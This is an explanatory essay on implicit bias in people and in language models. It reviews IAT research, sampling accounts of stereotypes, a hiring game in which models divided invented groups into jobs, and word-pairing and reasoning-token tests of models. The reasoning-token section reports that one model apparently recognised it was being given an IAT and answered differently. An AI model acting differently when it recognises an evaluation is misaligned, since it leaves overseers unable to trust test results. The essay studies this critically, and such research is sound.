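| First person | Opinion of second person | Result if associations simply add up | Actual evaluation of second person |
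|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Likes | Positive | Positive |
| Bad | Dislikes | Negative | Positive |
| Bad | Likes | Near neutral | Negative |

The middle row is the most informative. Participants evaluated the second person positively, even though they had encountered this person only alongside a bad person and a hostile opinion. They seem to have reasoned that an enemy's enemy is a friend. Mandelbaum points out that people can suppress an association, but suppressing a negative one would produce indifference, not liking.

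Thomas Mann and Melissa Ferguson (2015) showed that a single fact can reverse an implicit evaluation. Their participants read about a man who broke into his neighbours' houses, damaged them and took "precious things". They then learned that the houses were on fire and that the precious things were children. Their implicit evaluations of him changed from negative to positive, although the new fact removed none of the earlier pairings between the man and the damage.

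Both experiments used invented individuals, about whom participants knew almost nothing else. Biases about real social groups draw on far more experience, so they may be harder to revise. But Mandelbaum also cites experiments on race. In one, participants read either strong arguments for hiring more Black professors, such as smaller classes at no extra cost, or weak ones, such as making the university look trendy. Both versions mentioned Black professors equally often, but people who read the strong arguments had more favourable race IAT scores afterwards.

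This is weaker evidence for beliefs than it first appears. A strong argument might prompt readers to think of more good things about Black professors, and each good thought would create another positive pairing. A claim about trendiness could also seem slightly insulting. According to *Notes to Implicit Bias* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Alex Madva argues that associations can also form and change rapidly, while Neil Levy argues that implicit attitudes may have the structure of a statement without being beliefs.

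Byrd (2019), in *What We Can (and Can't) Infer about Implicit Bias from Debiasing Experiments*, also doubts that a successful argument would establish Mandelbaum's view. He argues that even if some interventions work by reasoning, both the purely associative account and its recent rival would be false, and a view that allows the two kinds of process to interact would fit better. The enemy's-enemy result does show that a purely associative account is too simple. But the belief account has difficulty explaining the low retest correlations, since people seldom get new evidence about race within a few days. It can explain them only if most of the variation is measurement error.

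### Fourteen years of change, then a reversal

Average scores can also change over many years. *Patterns of Implicit and Explicit Attitudes* (Charlesworth and Banaji, 2022) analysed 7.1 million tests that Americans took at Project Implicit between 2007 and 2020. Implicit bias about sexuality fell by 65%, about race by 26% and about skin tone by 25%, while bias about age, disability and body weight hardly changed. Stated bias fell on all six topics, least for age (22%) and most for race (98%).

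The visitors were volunteers. Most were women, most were white, and more were liberal than conservative. Charlesworth and Banaji weighted the results to keep the mix of people constant, but weighting cannot correct for unrecorded reasons for visiting the site. Different people also took the tests each year, so the figures show a change in the population, not in any individual.

The trends differ between countries. The University of Illinois' *Study finds global downturn in bias against stigmatized groups* (2025) describes a study of 1.4 million people in 33 countries from 2009 to 2019. The study found that implicit bias about sexuality fell by 36%, but bias about race stayed level and bias about skin tone rose by 20%.

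More recent American data reverse part of the earlier progress. *Patterns of Implicit and Explicit Attitudes V. Increase in bias from 2021-2024* (2026) used data from 2.5 million people. The largest increases were in bias about sexuality, transgender people, race and skin tone, where implicit scores rose by 6% to 13% and stated bias by 10% to 108%. (The largest percentages can be misleading. Stated racial bias had reached neutral in 2020, and even a small rise from near zero is a large percentage.)

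These trends show that implicit biases can change, contrary to the old assumption. They don't settle which account is right, because a society can, in the same decade, change its members' attitudes, the ideas its media bring to mind and the arguments its people hear. Stated attitudes about age and weight improved while implicit bias scores stayed level, so the IAT cannot simply be a noisier version of a questionnaire.

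### Constraints on a comparison with machines

Any comparison with human bias should use an average over many people, because a single person's score is too unstable to serve as a standard. It should also state where and when that average was measured. A race IAT result from 2007 is a poor benchmark for a model trained on text from 2024, and an American result may be wrong for another country.

We cannot assume that a test of associations shows how people or machines will act. In people, IAT scores predict behaviour only weakly, so a similarity between a model's WEAT score and a human IAT score doesn't show that the model and the person behave similarly. An IAT score also doesn't establish that a person has a hidden, unconscious prejudice, so a similar WEAT score doesn't show that a model shares one.

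In the enemy's-enemy experiment, people responded to what the sentence meant. A program that only counted which names appeared near unpleasant words would get the middle row of the table wrong. A full account of human implicit bias must explain this sensitivity to meaning as well as the effects of repeated pairings. Mandelbaum warns that learning from pairings does not guarantee that the result is a mere association, because repetition can also teach someone a belief. Evidence that a person or a model learned a bias from co-occurrence therefore does not establish what form the bias takes.

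## Stereotypes from selective experience, in people and in models

Psychologists have often explained stereotypes by faults in people, such as loyalty to their own group or limits on attention and memory. Another explanation is that people see too little evidence about a group, or a one-sided selection of it, so even someone who remembers and reasons well can form a false belief. People partly choose this evidence themselves, because they go back to those who treated them well and avoid the rest. In recent experiments that used a game, such choices created stereotypes about groups that did not differ, and most language models that played the game divided the groups more sharply than people did.

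### Sound reasoning from a skewed sample

The psychologist Klaus Fiedler set out this explanation in *Beware of samples! A cognitive-ecological sampling approach to judgment biases* (2000). People can't directly observe how honest or capable a group is, so they estimate it from a sample of the group members they meet or the memories that come to mind. Whatever is nearby, striking or already the focus of attention is more likely to enter the sample. Fiedler argues that people lack the ability to notice and correct for this, so the skew carries over into their judgements.

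A later book, *Information Sampling and Adaptive Cognition*, compares the mind to a statistician who is naive about where her data come from. She describes her sample accurately but treats it as the whole population. Fiedler, Juslin and Denrell, in *Sampling in Judgment and Decision Making*, apply the idea to experts. A judge's assessment of guilt or a teacher's opinion of a pupil depends mainly on the quality of the evidence they have sampled, so their judgement can be biased even when their memory and reasoning are not.

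This closely resembles how a program is trained, which is by minimizing its average error over the sample, without any reference to the population. But a person often has information that such a program lacks. A detective who mostly meets suspects knows how she came to meet them, so she could allow for it when she estimates how honest the people of a neighbourhood are, though according to Fiedler she usually won't.

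### The smaller group looks worse

In 1976, the psychologists David Hamilton and Robert Gifford showed that people can see a link between a group and bad behaviour that their sample does not contain. According to Save My Exams' *Two Key Studies of Cognitive Biases*, 40 American students read statements about the behaviour of 26 members of an invented group A and 13 members of an invented group B. Psychology Rocks' *Year 12 Psychology* (2018) puts the ratio of desirable to undesirable behaviours at nine to four in both groups, which gives these counts:

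| Behaviour | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Desirable | 18 | 9 |
| Undesirable | 8 | 4 |

There were fewer examples of group B, but both groups behaved well 69% of the time, so the PMI between either group and bad behaviour is zero, as it was between "visitor" and the two pronouns. The students still thought less of B, an effect psychologists call an illusory correlation. Save My Exams' *Key Study* reports mean scores of 6.7 for A and 6.0 for B on desirable social behaviour, and 4.4 for A and 5.6 for B on undesirable behaviour.

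The traditional explanation is that cases of a rare kind of person doing a rare kind of thing stand out, so people remember them too well. If so, the fault lies in attention or memory rather than in the sample, which is a problem for a pure sampling account. Eder, Fiedler and Hamm-Eder (2011) found some support for a processing fault, since the illusion was stronger in people with less working memory and in people given a second task that took up memory.

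However, the illusion also appeared when participants had not seen which group went with which behaviour, so they had no striking pairs to remember. Eder's team suggests that people associate the more common group with the more common behaviour, and the rarer group with the rarer behaviour. If most people belong to group A and most behaviour is good, A seems to be the good group.

A shortage of evidence may contribute too. Suppose a careful reader starts by assuming that each group behaves well half the time, and gives this assumption the weight of one good act and one bad one. After reading all the statements, her estimate is 19/28, or 67.9%, for A and 10/15, or 66.7%, for B. This tiny difference favours A and shrinks as she reads more. Murphy, Schmeer and colleagues (2011) found in *Making the illusory correlation effect appear and then disappear* that the illusion also weakened as participants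 kept learning.

### How avoidance preserves a bad impression

Hamilton and Gifford chose the statements that their students read, but in everyday life a person's opinion of a group affects how much more she will learn about it. Jerker Denrell showed in 2005 that this makes bad impressions last longer than good ones. Someone who wrongly thinks well of a group keeps meeting its members and finds out her mistake, but a mistaken bad impression keeps her away, so she never learns that it is wrong.

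Suppose 70% of encounters with a group are pleasant, and 1,000 people each meet one member. About 700 have a good experience, continue to meet members of the group and eventually estimate the rate accurately at 70%. The other 300 avoid the group after one bad experience, so their estimate stays at 0%. The average estimate is 0.7 × 70% + 0.3 × 0% = 49%, even though everyone remembers their encounters correctly.

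In 2010, Fetchenhauer and Dunning used this idea to explain why people underestimate how trustworthy others are. Le Mens and Denrell extended it in 2011, showing that even someone who updates her beliefs perfectly can become biased if information is always available about one group but not about another.

### Four equally helpful groups

In *Globally Inaccurate Stereotypes Can Result From Locally Adaptive Exploration*, Bai, Fiske and Griffiths (2022) removed as many causes of stereotypes other than selective experience as they could. Their four groups are the same size and help a stranger equally often, 90% of the time. The stranger belongs to none of the groups and has no initial preference among them. In each of 40 rounds, she asks a member of one group for help and sees only whether that person helps.

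She faces what computer scientists call a multi-armed bandit problem, named after the slot machine. She can exploit what she knows by returning to a group that has helped, or explore by trying another, which might be better or worse. Thompson sampling is a standard solution with good theoretical guarantees, and it describes people's choices in such tasks fairly well.

The method represents the stranger's belief about each group by a beta distribution, written Beta(a, b), which spreads probability over all possible rates of helping from 0 to 1. Its mean is a / (a + b). Every group starts at Beta(1, 1), which treats all rates as equally likely and has a mean of 0.5. Each round then has three steps:

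1. Draw one random value from each group's distribution.
2. Ask the group with the highest value for help.
3. Add 1 to that group's a if the person helps, or to its b if not.

The table shows how quickly early luck matters when the stranger has approached only one group and the other three are still at Beta(1, 1).

| Experience with the group | Belief | Mean | Chance of choosing it next |
|---|---|---|---|
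| None | Beta(1, 1) | 0.50 | 25% |
| One success | Beta(2, 1) | 0.67 | 40% |
| Two successes | Beta(3, 1) | 0.75 | 50% |
| Ten successes | Beta(11, 1) | 0.92 | 79% |
| One failure | Beta(1, 2) | 0.33 | 10% |

The first group she tries will probably help, so she will probably return to it, and it will probably help again. If it helps in 18 of 20 rounds, its mean rises to 19/22, or 0.86, which is close to the truth. A group she never approaches stays at 0.5. She has found a group that suits her purpose, but she now rates equally helpful groups very differently.

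Bai's team ran 50 simulated games. Thompson sampling concentrated on one group and estimated it more highly than the rest, whereas choosing groups at random gave equal contact and more accurate estimates. When the groups really differed, helping 10%, 30%, 50% and 90% of the time, Thompson sampling found the best one and estimated most of the groups accurately. An initial preference for one group, set at Beta(10, 1), made the simulations settle on it faster.

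The low estimate for neglected groups depends on the stranger's starting belief. Beta(1, 1) represents complete ignorance, and its mean of 0.5 is low only because the true rate is 0.9. If she began by expecting most people to be helpful, she would neglect the same groups but judge them more accurately. Her belief about these groups is also very uncertain, and it becomes a stereotype only if she reports or acts on the mean as if it were knowledge.

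### Testing the idea on people

Bai's team then tested 2,404 people in two online experiments set in an imaginary place called Toma City. Some participants chose business partners from four invented peoples, the Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki, and earned a point worth one cent for each partner who helped. For other participants, the program picked partners at random. At the end, participants estimated how many times out of 100 each group would help. In some conditions of the first experiment, the groups differed in how often they helped, or participants first read a flattering stereotype about one of them. The table omits those conditions, so the right answer was 90 for every group in it.

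| How participants met partners | Top-ranked group | Bottom-ranked group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: own choice | 86 | 42 | 44 |
| Experiment 1: random | 93 | 76 | 17 |
| Experiment 2: own choice | 84 | 52 | 32 |
| Experiment 2: another person's choices and results | 89 | 54 | 35 |
| Experiment 2: another person's choices, results shuffled | 91 | 59 | 32 |
| Experiment 2: random | 90 | 68 | 22 |

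Even people who had met ten members of each group at random seem to have ranked the groups. Part of the gap between groups arose because the researchers sorted each participant's groups before averaging, which turns random differences into a trend. Comparing the conditions avoids this problem. Choosing one's own partners widened the gap from 17 to 44 points in the first experiment and from 22 to 32 in the second.

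The effect, measured by how much each participant's four estimates varied, was 1.14 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.43 in the second. The second figure is more reliable because that experiment had about 500 people in each condition, while the main comparison in the first involved only 100 of its 399 participants.

The second experiment also tested whether the act of choosing biases people. Some participants only watched a sequence of partners and results copied from someone who had chosen freely. Their estimates varied slightly more than those of people who chose for themselves, so the selective sample was enough to produce the bias. Shuffling the results while keeping the same partners reduced the variation a little, as the model predicted.

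Luck determined which group each participant came to favour, so different participants could have different favourites. Bai and her co-authors acknowledge that their experiments therefore explain individual stereotypes, not those a whole society shares. If a thousand employers each developed a random prejudice, the prejudices would largely cancel out. A shared stereotype needs something more, such as a common starting bias or people passing on their impressions.

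### From favourites to job types

Real stereotypes are also more complicated than a ranking from good to bad. People may think of one group as capable but cold and another as kind but incompetent. Bai, Griffiths and Fiske, in *Costly Exploration Produces Stereotypes With Dimensions of Warmth and Competence*, extended the game to explain such patterns. The player now advises the mayor of Toma City on filling 20 kinds of job, which fall into four types:

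- doctors and teachers, whom people see as competent and warm
- lawyers and bankers, seen as competent but less warm
- childcare aides and receptionists, seen as warm but less competent
- janitors and dishwashers, seen as neither

Every applicant has a 90% chance of succeeding in any job, whatever their group, but the player sees results only for those she hires. If a Tufa does well as a doctor, the player may then hire a Tufa as a vet because the two jobs seem alike. In the simulation, her belief about a group is therefore about how the group's success depends on the warmth and competence a job requires.

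In an experiment with 1,310 people, participants who made their own choices distributed the jobs much less evenly among the groups than the mayor, who chose at random. They also later rated the groups as more different in trustworthiness and competence than participants who had watched the mayor did. One participant sent Aimas to the first type of job, Tufas to the second, Wekis to the third and Rekus to the fourth, then described each group in line with its job. Not everyone showed such a clear pattern.

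If the cause is that people feel they lose out by trying an unfamiliar group, reducing that loss should help. Bai and colleagues tested this on 807 further participants by paying a bonus for variety, cutting the success rate or making two groups unavailable most of the time. All three changes made hiring more varied. They also reduced differences in how participants rated the groups, though less strongly, so fairer hiring did not fully correct participants' beliefs.

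### The same game with language models

In *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration* (2025, expanded in 2026), Wu, Liu and colleagues had language models play the hiring game. In each round, a model read about a vacancy, chose one of the four groups to hire from and was told whether the hire had succeeded. Each model played 30 games of 40 rounds with each style of prompt.

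Wu's team measured the division of jobs with a stratification index:

SI = 2 − average entropy of the groups' job types

Entropy measures how evenly a group's hires are spread over the four job types. It is 2 bits if they are spread equally and 0 if they are all of one type. The index is therefore 0 when every group does every type of job equally, 1 when each group is split evenly between two types, and 2 when each group does only one. If the four types are equally common, the index equals the mutual information between group and job type, which is the average PMI over all the hires.

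| Player | Stratification index |
|---|---|
| Random assignment | 0.25 |
| People | 0.84 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, reasoning before each answer | 0.89 |
| Leading models, average | 1.39 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.41 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, answering directly | 1.79 |
| OpenAI o3 | 1.83 |

Random assignment scores above 0 because ten or so hires per group rarely divide evenly among four types.

Newer and larger models had higher scores than older and smaller ones in the same family. Models that did better on BBQ, a standard test for known stereotypes, also tended to have higher scores. Wu and colleagues suggest that better models draw firmer conclusions from past results, which leads them to repeat early successes.

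The index does not measure whether a group gets any work. A player who hired Tufas for every job would spread them evenly over the four job types, so a low score does not prove fairness. Claude 3 Haiku's score was less than an eighth of Claude Sonnet 4's and slightly below what random assignment would give. Either careful rotation among groups or hiring one group for everything could produce such a score.

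The scores also measure the models' choices rather than their opinions. Every applicant had a 90% chance of success, so a model could repeat its first successful pairings without doing worse, and it was instructed only to make successful hires. The models were also told that jobs "may require different kinds of skills", which could encourage matching groups to jobs. People faced the same incentives, but their later ratings showed that they had come to believe the groups differed.

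### Formed during the game

Models might have divided the groups because of associations they had already learned in training. Wu's team tested this by comparing the types of job each group received across games. Their measure is 0 if a group gets the same mix of jobs every time, and higher if the mix varies. It averaged 0.52 for the models and 0.47 for people, so a group that became doctors in one game often became janitors in another.

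Learned stereotypes produced little variation in a second version of the game, which used White, Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants and jobs that Americans associate with each group. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash again divided the jobs sharply, with stratification scores from 1.21 to 1.52. But the measure of variation was only 0.14 to 0.30, because the same groups tended to get the same jobs.

Wu's team also asked the models to fill single vacancies, with no earlier results to learn from. Across 400 such choices per model and prompt, the stratification scores ranged from 0.026 to 0.234. All the scores were below the random baseline, so the researchers conclude that the models began with no links between the invented names and the jobs.

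That comparison is too generous if it uses the 0.25 baseline from the 40-round game, because chance has much less effect over 400 choices. Random assignment would score only about 0.02 if each group received about 100 jobs. Some models therefore probably began with weak associations. Claude Sonnet 4, answering directly, had the highest score and unusually low variation between games (0.30). A slight initial preference may have guided its first choices, which early successes then reinforced. For most models, the variation between games is still good evidence that the particular stereotypes formed during play.

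The models may have imitated published research. Toma City and its four peoples had appeared in papers by Bai's team since 2022, and Yechiam and Tarabeih warn that models can pick up human biases from papers that describe them. But imitation of this one game is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Wu and colleagues found average scores of 1.13 when models resettled refugees from four small Asian peoples in Canadian cities, and 1.26 when they assigned conscripts to military camps.

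A model's weights do not change during the game. Its earlier choices and their results are in its context, the text it receives before each answer, and a new game begins without them. The stereotype that Tufas make good doctors is therefore in the context, while the tendency to settle on early successes comes from the weights. Balancing the training data for each group would not prevent this kind of stereotype, because the data contain no facts about Tufas. Starting a new conversation would remove the stereotype, unless the system saves notes between tasks, as many AI agents do.

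### What reduced the division

Wu's team tried a wide range of remedies. Asking models to reason before answering lowered most scores, but the drop was often not statistically significant. Raising the temperature to 1.5, which makes word choice more random, had a significant effect on only one of the four models tested, and that model still scored 0.91.

Cutting the success rate from 90% to 10% helped more, since repeated failure is a reason to try other groups. At the 10% rate, Llama 4 Maverick scored 0.31 when it reasoned first and 1.23 when it answered directly. With more realistic rates, from 6% to 87% depending on the job, GPT-4o scored 0.60 with reasoning and 0.82 without.

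In the refugee version, telling the models each person's age and education lowered the score by 0.70 on average, while telling them hair colour and tattoo shape lowered it by only 0.42. Extra details apparently give a model other ways to explain a success or failure, and lower the score more when they seem relevant.

Telling models to be fair, or that the city valued diversity, had mixed results. The most effective change was a bonus for variety, added to the point for a successful hire:

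bonus = 1 / (1 + number of earlier hires from that group for that type of job)

The first Tufa in a type of job earns one extra point, the second earns half a point, and the third earns a third of a point. With this rule, every model except Gemini scored below both random assignment and people offered the same bonus. The low scores show that the models followed the incentive to rotate, but not that they discovered the groups were equal.

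Wu's team found that the bonus lowered the number of successful hires when groups really did differ in their suitability for particular jobs, for example because of their education. An employer may not know in advance whether the groups differ in this way.

The team also tested whether models could detect real differences. Each group had a 90% success rate in its best type of job and rates of 85%, 80% and 75% in the others. After 80 rounds, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash named the best group for a job 26% of the time, about as often as they would by guessing. Even a player who split the 80 hires equally among all combinations of group and job type would see only five results for each, and would pick the right group about 39% of the time. The models therefore failed partly because they explored too little, but much of the remaining failure is explained by how little evidence 80 hires provide.

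### Hiring algorithms that value exploration

Employers face a version of the same problem, because they learn how good an applicant is only by interviewing or hiring them. In *Hiring as Exploration* (*Review of Economic Studies*, 2025), Li, Raymond and Bergman compared two résumé-screening algorithms on a large American company's records for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science.

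One algorithm used supervised learning to predict from past cases how likely each applicant was to receive and accept an offer, and selected those with the highest predictions. The other explored by adding a bonus for uncertainty to each prediction. Suppose the prediction is 30% for one applicant, give or take 5 points, and 25% for another, give or take 15 because the company has seen few people with a similar background. Supervised learning ranks the first applicant higher, but the exploring algorithm ranks the second higher because it compares the tops of the two ranges, 35% and 40%. Both algorithms added the results of their selections to their training data, as far as the records allowed.

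| Who selects applicants for interview | Black or Hispanic share of those selected | Share of those selected who would be hired |
|---|---|---|
| Company's recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Supervised learning | 4.2% | 32% |
| Exploring algorithm | 24.3% | 27% |

Both algorithms chose applicants who were far more likely to be hired than those the recruiters chose. Supervised learning did slightly better on this measure but more than halved the share of Black and Hispanic interviewees. The exploring algorithm more than doubled that share without any instruction to seek diversity. A version without access to race, ethnicity or gender also selected more Black, Hispanic and female applicants than the recruiters did.

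The hiring rates for the algorithms are estimates, because the company never interviewed many of the people they selected. Li and colleagues inferred those applicants' chances from similar people who did get interviews. The estimates would be misleading if recruiters had noticed something important that the records left out. But the company assigned résumés to recruiters at random, and the applicants chosen by strict recruiters did no better than those chosen by lenient ones, which suggests that the recruiters had no such insight. The hiring rates also depend on the company's own judgement, which may be biased. Job ratings and promotions, available for only a few of the people hired, gave no sign that the algorithms' preferred applicants performed worse.

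Thompson sampling also explores, yet it produced the stereotypes in Toma City. The results differ partly because the two cases started differently. In Toma City, the player knew equally little about every group at first and had little reason to keep looking once one had proved reliable. The company already had many records of some kinds of applicant and few of others, so a bonus for uncertainty favoured the applicants the company knew least about. At a company whose past applicants were mostly Black or Hispanic, the same rule could favour white applicants.

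## Testing language models for implicit bias

Language models learn stereotypes about real groups in training, but not about the invented peoples of Toma City. Companies use post-training to stop a chatbot from endorsing these stereotypes, so asking it directly may reveal little about the associations it has learned. Psychologists faced a similar problem with people who deny being prejudiced, and several teams have adapted one of their tests, the IAT, for language models.

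In psychology, "implicit" can mean that a test is indirect, that a mental process is automatic or that a person is unaware of it. None of these meanings applies easily to a language model, which produces all its answers with the same weights. Researchers have instead looked for implicit bias in how models pair words, how much reasoning they produce and what their internal vectors represent.

### Pairing words with names

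WEAT requires access to a model's vectors, which many companies keep private. *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test that needs only an ordinary prompt. The prompt lists words such as "wedding", "office", "parents" and "salary" in random order, and the model must write either "Julia" or "Ben" after each one.

The score is the share of family words paired with Julia plus the share of office words paired with Ben, minus 1. It ranges from −1 to 1, and a model that chose names at random would average 0.

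| Pairings | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Julia with all 7 family words, Ben with all 7 office words | 7/7 + 7/7 − 1 | 1 |
| Julia with 3 of 7 family words, Ben with 6 of 7 office words | 3/7 + 6/7 − 1 | 0.29 |
| GPT-4: "girl" with 5 of 7 humanities, "boy" with 5 of 7 sciences | 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 | 0.43 |
| GPT-4: "black" with all 8 negative words, "white" with all 8 positive words | 8/8 + 8/8 − 1 | 1 |

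(The formula in the paper divides by the number of words each name received, which would make the second score 0.35. The paper's worked examples use the simpler rule.)

A model choosing at random would score 0.43 or more on 14 words about 9% of the time, so the score on the list of school subjects is weak evidence by itself. A random model would get the perfect score on 16 words once in 65,536 attempts.

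Bai's team ran its main tests between March and May 2024 on eight models: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, Claude 3 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus, three sizes of Llama 2 Chat, and Alpaca, a small model based on Llama. They tested 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health with more than 33,000 prompts and found bias on 19. The exceptions concerned Asian and Hispanic names. Bias was strongest for race, and the two smallest models showed the least. Some of the bias favored a minority, since the models associated gay people with positive words.

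GPT-4 had done very well on direct tests. BBQ, the test for known stereotypes, includes questions that do not give enough information to choose between two people. GPT-4 correctly answered 98% of these by saying that it could not tell. But when asked to check its own word pairings for bias, it largely failed to find any.

Other researchers have extended the test to new groups. *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* (2026) reports that models mostly paired negative words with "transgender" and positive ones with "cisgender", regardless of the prompt's language.

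### From word lists to decisions

A biased word list matters more if it predicts how a model treats people. Bai and her co-authors therefore wrote decision tasks to match the lists. In one, the model writes short profiles of Julia and Ben, a young married couple, and then recommends one of them to lead a workshop on weddings and the other to lead one on management. In another, it decides which of two preschoolers, one Black and one white, should draw "painful" and which should draw "joyful".

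The models' decisions were also biased on 19 of the 21 stereotypes, though less strongly than their word lists. The models refused to answer about 20% of the time. GPT-4 was more likely to recommend a Black candidate for a secretary job and a white candidate for an executive job.

In GPT-4, a one-point increase in the word bias score was associated with 2.68 times the odds of a decision against the disadvantaged group. If such a decision had a 50% probability at a score of 0, it would have a 73% probability at a score of 1.

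This probably overstates how well the word test predicts behaviour. To match each word list with a decision, Bai's team put both tasks in the same prompt, so GPT-4's own list was still in its context when it made the decision. Having just written "Ben" after "management" could easily lead the model to choose Ben for the management workshop. The decisions were also very similar in content to the lists, as Bai and colleagues acknowledge.

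Bias was weaker when GPT-4 did not have to compare two people. It said yes about 91% of the time when asked only whether a female student should study science, and 100% of the time when asked the same about the humanities. A small difference like this can decide every case if the model must assign one person to each subject, as in the kitchen example.

### The same lists given to people

The word test can exaggerate small preferences in the same way. Suppose a model gives the stereotypical name a probability of 55% for every word. If it sampled each name separately, its average score would be 0.55 + 0.55 − 1 = 0.1. If it always chose the more probable name, the score would be 1. The first few pairings can also set a pattern for the rest of the list.

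In sample outputs from *The Illusion of Debiasing* (2026), GPT-4o mini paired all eight phrases about guilt with "black" and all eight about innocence with "white". With the surnames Kim and Fraser, it paired all four pleasant words with Kim and all four unpleasant ones with Fraser. The model may simply have sorted each list into good and bad words and then assigned a label to each half, since it seems unlikely that it learned an extreme preference for Korean surnames over Scottish ones.

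People seem to do this too. In *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal*, Oldenhof, Rosseel and colleagues (2026) gave a version of the test to 40 Dutch speakers and seven language models. Straattaal is an informal variety of Dutch with many words from migrants' languages, such as "doekoe" for money. The task was to match Straattaal words and their Standard Dutch equivalents with names such as Mohamed and Thomas.

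Participants completed 160 lists, and 100 were perfectly stereotypical. The participants had apparently noticed that there were two kinds of words and applied a rule. Oldenhof's team concludes that the test is indirect, because it doesn't ask for an opinion, but that it doesn't measure automatic associations.

The team also asked for direct ratings of how strongly each variety was linked with people from a migration background, on a 100-point scale. The table shows the rating for Straattaal minus the rating for Standard Dutch. The human ratings come from a separate group of 83 people.

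| Respondent | Word-pairing score | Difference in direct ratings |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.84 | 45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.87 | 50 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.80 | 50 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.67 | 34 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.48 | −2 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.05 | −18 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 showed the same association in their explicit answers as in their word lists. Only Gemma 3 12B resembled a person with a hidden bias, pairing the words stereotypically but rating the two varieties about equally.

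Across models and prompts, the two measures correlated at 0.58. Among the 83 people, IAT scores and ratings correlated at only 0.19. Oldenhof and colleagues suggest that people's answers may come from partly separate processes, while a model's answers all come from the same learned associations. But a narrow range of scores also tends to lower a correlation, and nearly everyone in the human sample showed the association, while the models differed greatly from one another.

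Straattaal also shows that a high score is not always evidence of prejudice. It developed in communities with many migrants, so pairing "doekoe" with Mohamed partly reflects accurate knowledge of Dutch society, but no such knowledge could justify pairing "black" with guilt.

### Errors and reasoning tokens

The IAT measures how difficult people find a task rather than which answers they prefer. Lee and Lai (2025), in *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models*, looked for a similar measure in reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the study in November 2026. The study's second author, Calvin Lai, is the psychologist who tested the nine brief interventions on students.

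Each prompt lists the names and words in the test, then gives a rule, such as "always categorize men as related to career and women as related to family". The model must apply the rule to one name, such as Steve. In the other condition, the rule links men with family and women with career. The two tasks are equally simple, so Lee and Lai compare how many reasoning tokens the model uses in each. In their example, the model uses 64 tokens to categorize Steve under the stereotypical rule and 192 under the reversed one.

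They ran ten such tests on five models, with 20 versions of the wording. OpenAI's o3-mini used more tokens for the reversed rule in nine tests, and 53% more on average. DeepSeek-R1, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3 8B showed the same pattern in most tests, though DeepSeek-R1's effects were smaller.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet instead used more tokens for the stereotypical rule in all six tests about race or gender. It matched the other models on flowers and insects, musical instruments and weapons, and young and old people.

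One explanation is that Claude recognised the test. It used the abbreviation "IAT" in 16% of its reasoning and discussed the relevance of bias to the task in 88%, compared with less than 4% for the other models whose reasoning Lee and Lai could read. But recognition alone doesn't explain the reversal, because Claude mentioned the IAT almost three times as often under the reversed rule, where it used fewer tokens.

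The models also differed in when they refused. Nearly all refusals concerned race, and Lee and Lai left refusals out of the main results because they tend to be long. About 84% of Claude's refusals came under the stereotypical rule, whereas about 85% of o3-mini's came under the reversed rule, which linked African-American names with pleasant words and European-American names with unpleasant ones.

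Token counts differ from reaction times because people taking the IAT have little time to deliberate, whereas a reasoning model has no time limit and its extra tokens are a written form of deliberation. A longer answer could mean that the reversed rule was harder for the model to apply, or that some of the reasoning went into checking whether such an unusual instruction was intended. Lee and Lai analysed the content of the reasoning and found no clear explanation for the difference in length.

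Cohen and Kincaid (2026), in *A Two-Stage Statistical Framework for Evaluating Associative Interference in Large Language Models*, tested for bias by counting mistakes. In the first condition, a model sees a career word and must choose between "male + career" and "female + family". The first option is correct because it contains the word's category. In the second condition, the choice is between "male + family" and "female + career". If gender associations interfere with the task, the model will make more mistakes in the second condition.

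| Model | Extra mistakes, career and family | Extra mistakes, science and arts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8.6 points | 2.0 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.7 points | 0.2 points |
| GPT-5 | 0.4 points | 0.1 points |

The models answered more than 98% of the questions in the required format, and Cohen and Kincaid analysed refusals separately, so refusals do not explain these differences. Claude's 8.6 points amount to about seven extra mistakes on 80 words, with a plausible range of about two to 14. GPT-5's near-zero result doesn't prove that it lacks the association, since the task may have been too easy for it. The results do show that this kind of interference depends on the model.

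### Race or colour?

Post-training can apparently reduce the bias in a model's stated opinions while increasing the bias in its word pairings. In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) compared Meta's Llama 3 70B before and after post-training. In direct prompts, they asked the model how far it agreed that, for example, "black" was related to "revolver" and "white" to "wallet". In indirect prompts, they asked it to pair the same words.

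| Biased answers | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prompts | 49.6% | 8.1% |
| Indirect prompts | 64.1% | 91.4% |

An unbiased model would score close to 0% on the direct prompts and 50% on the indirect ones. Some of the increase on the indirect prompts may come from models following instructions better. A model without post-training often answers such prompts erratically, which would pull its score towards 50%.

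Sun's team suspected that the later version read "black" and "white" as colours. When they used names such as DeShawn and Jake instead, only 38.5% of the answers were biased. When the prompt said that "black" and "white" were colours, 93.6% were biased, nearly the same share as with no explanation.

They then asked a smaller model, Llama 3 8B, whether a placeholder referred to race or colour, and replaced the model's internal vector for the placeholder with the one it had formed for "black" or "white" in a word-pairing prompt. A positive score in the next table means the new vector raised the probability of "color" more than that of "race".

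| Where the vector came from | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| "Black" and "white" without explanation | −0.022 | 0.188 |
| "Black" and "white" described as colours | −0.022 | 0.189 |
| Names associated with a race | −0.038 | −0.345 |

After post-training, the model's vectors for the unexplained words were therefore much like its vectors for colours. Sun and colleagues propose that post-training teaches a model to avoid stereotypes when it represents race, and that this safeguard fails when the model does not represent race.

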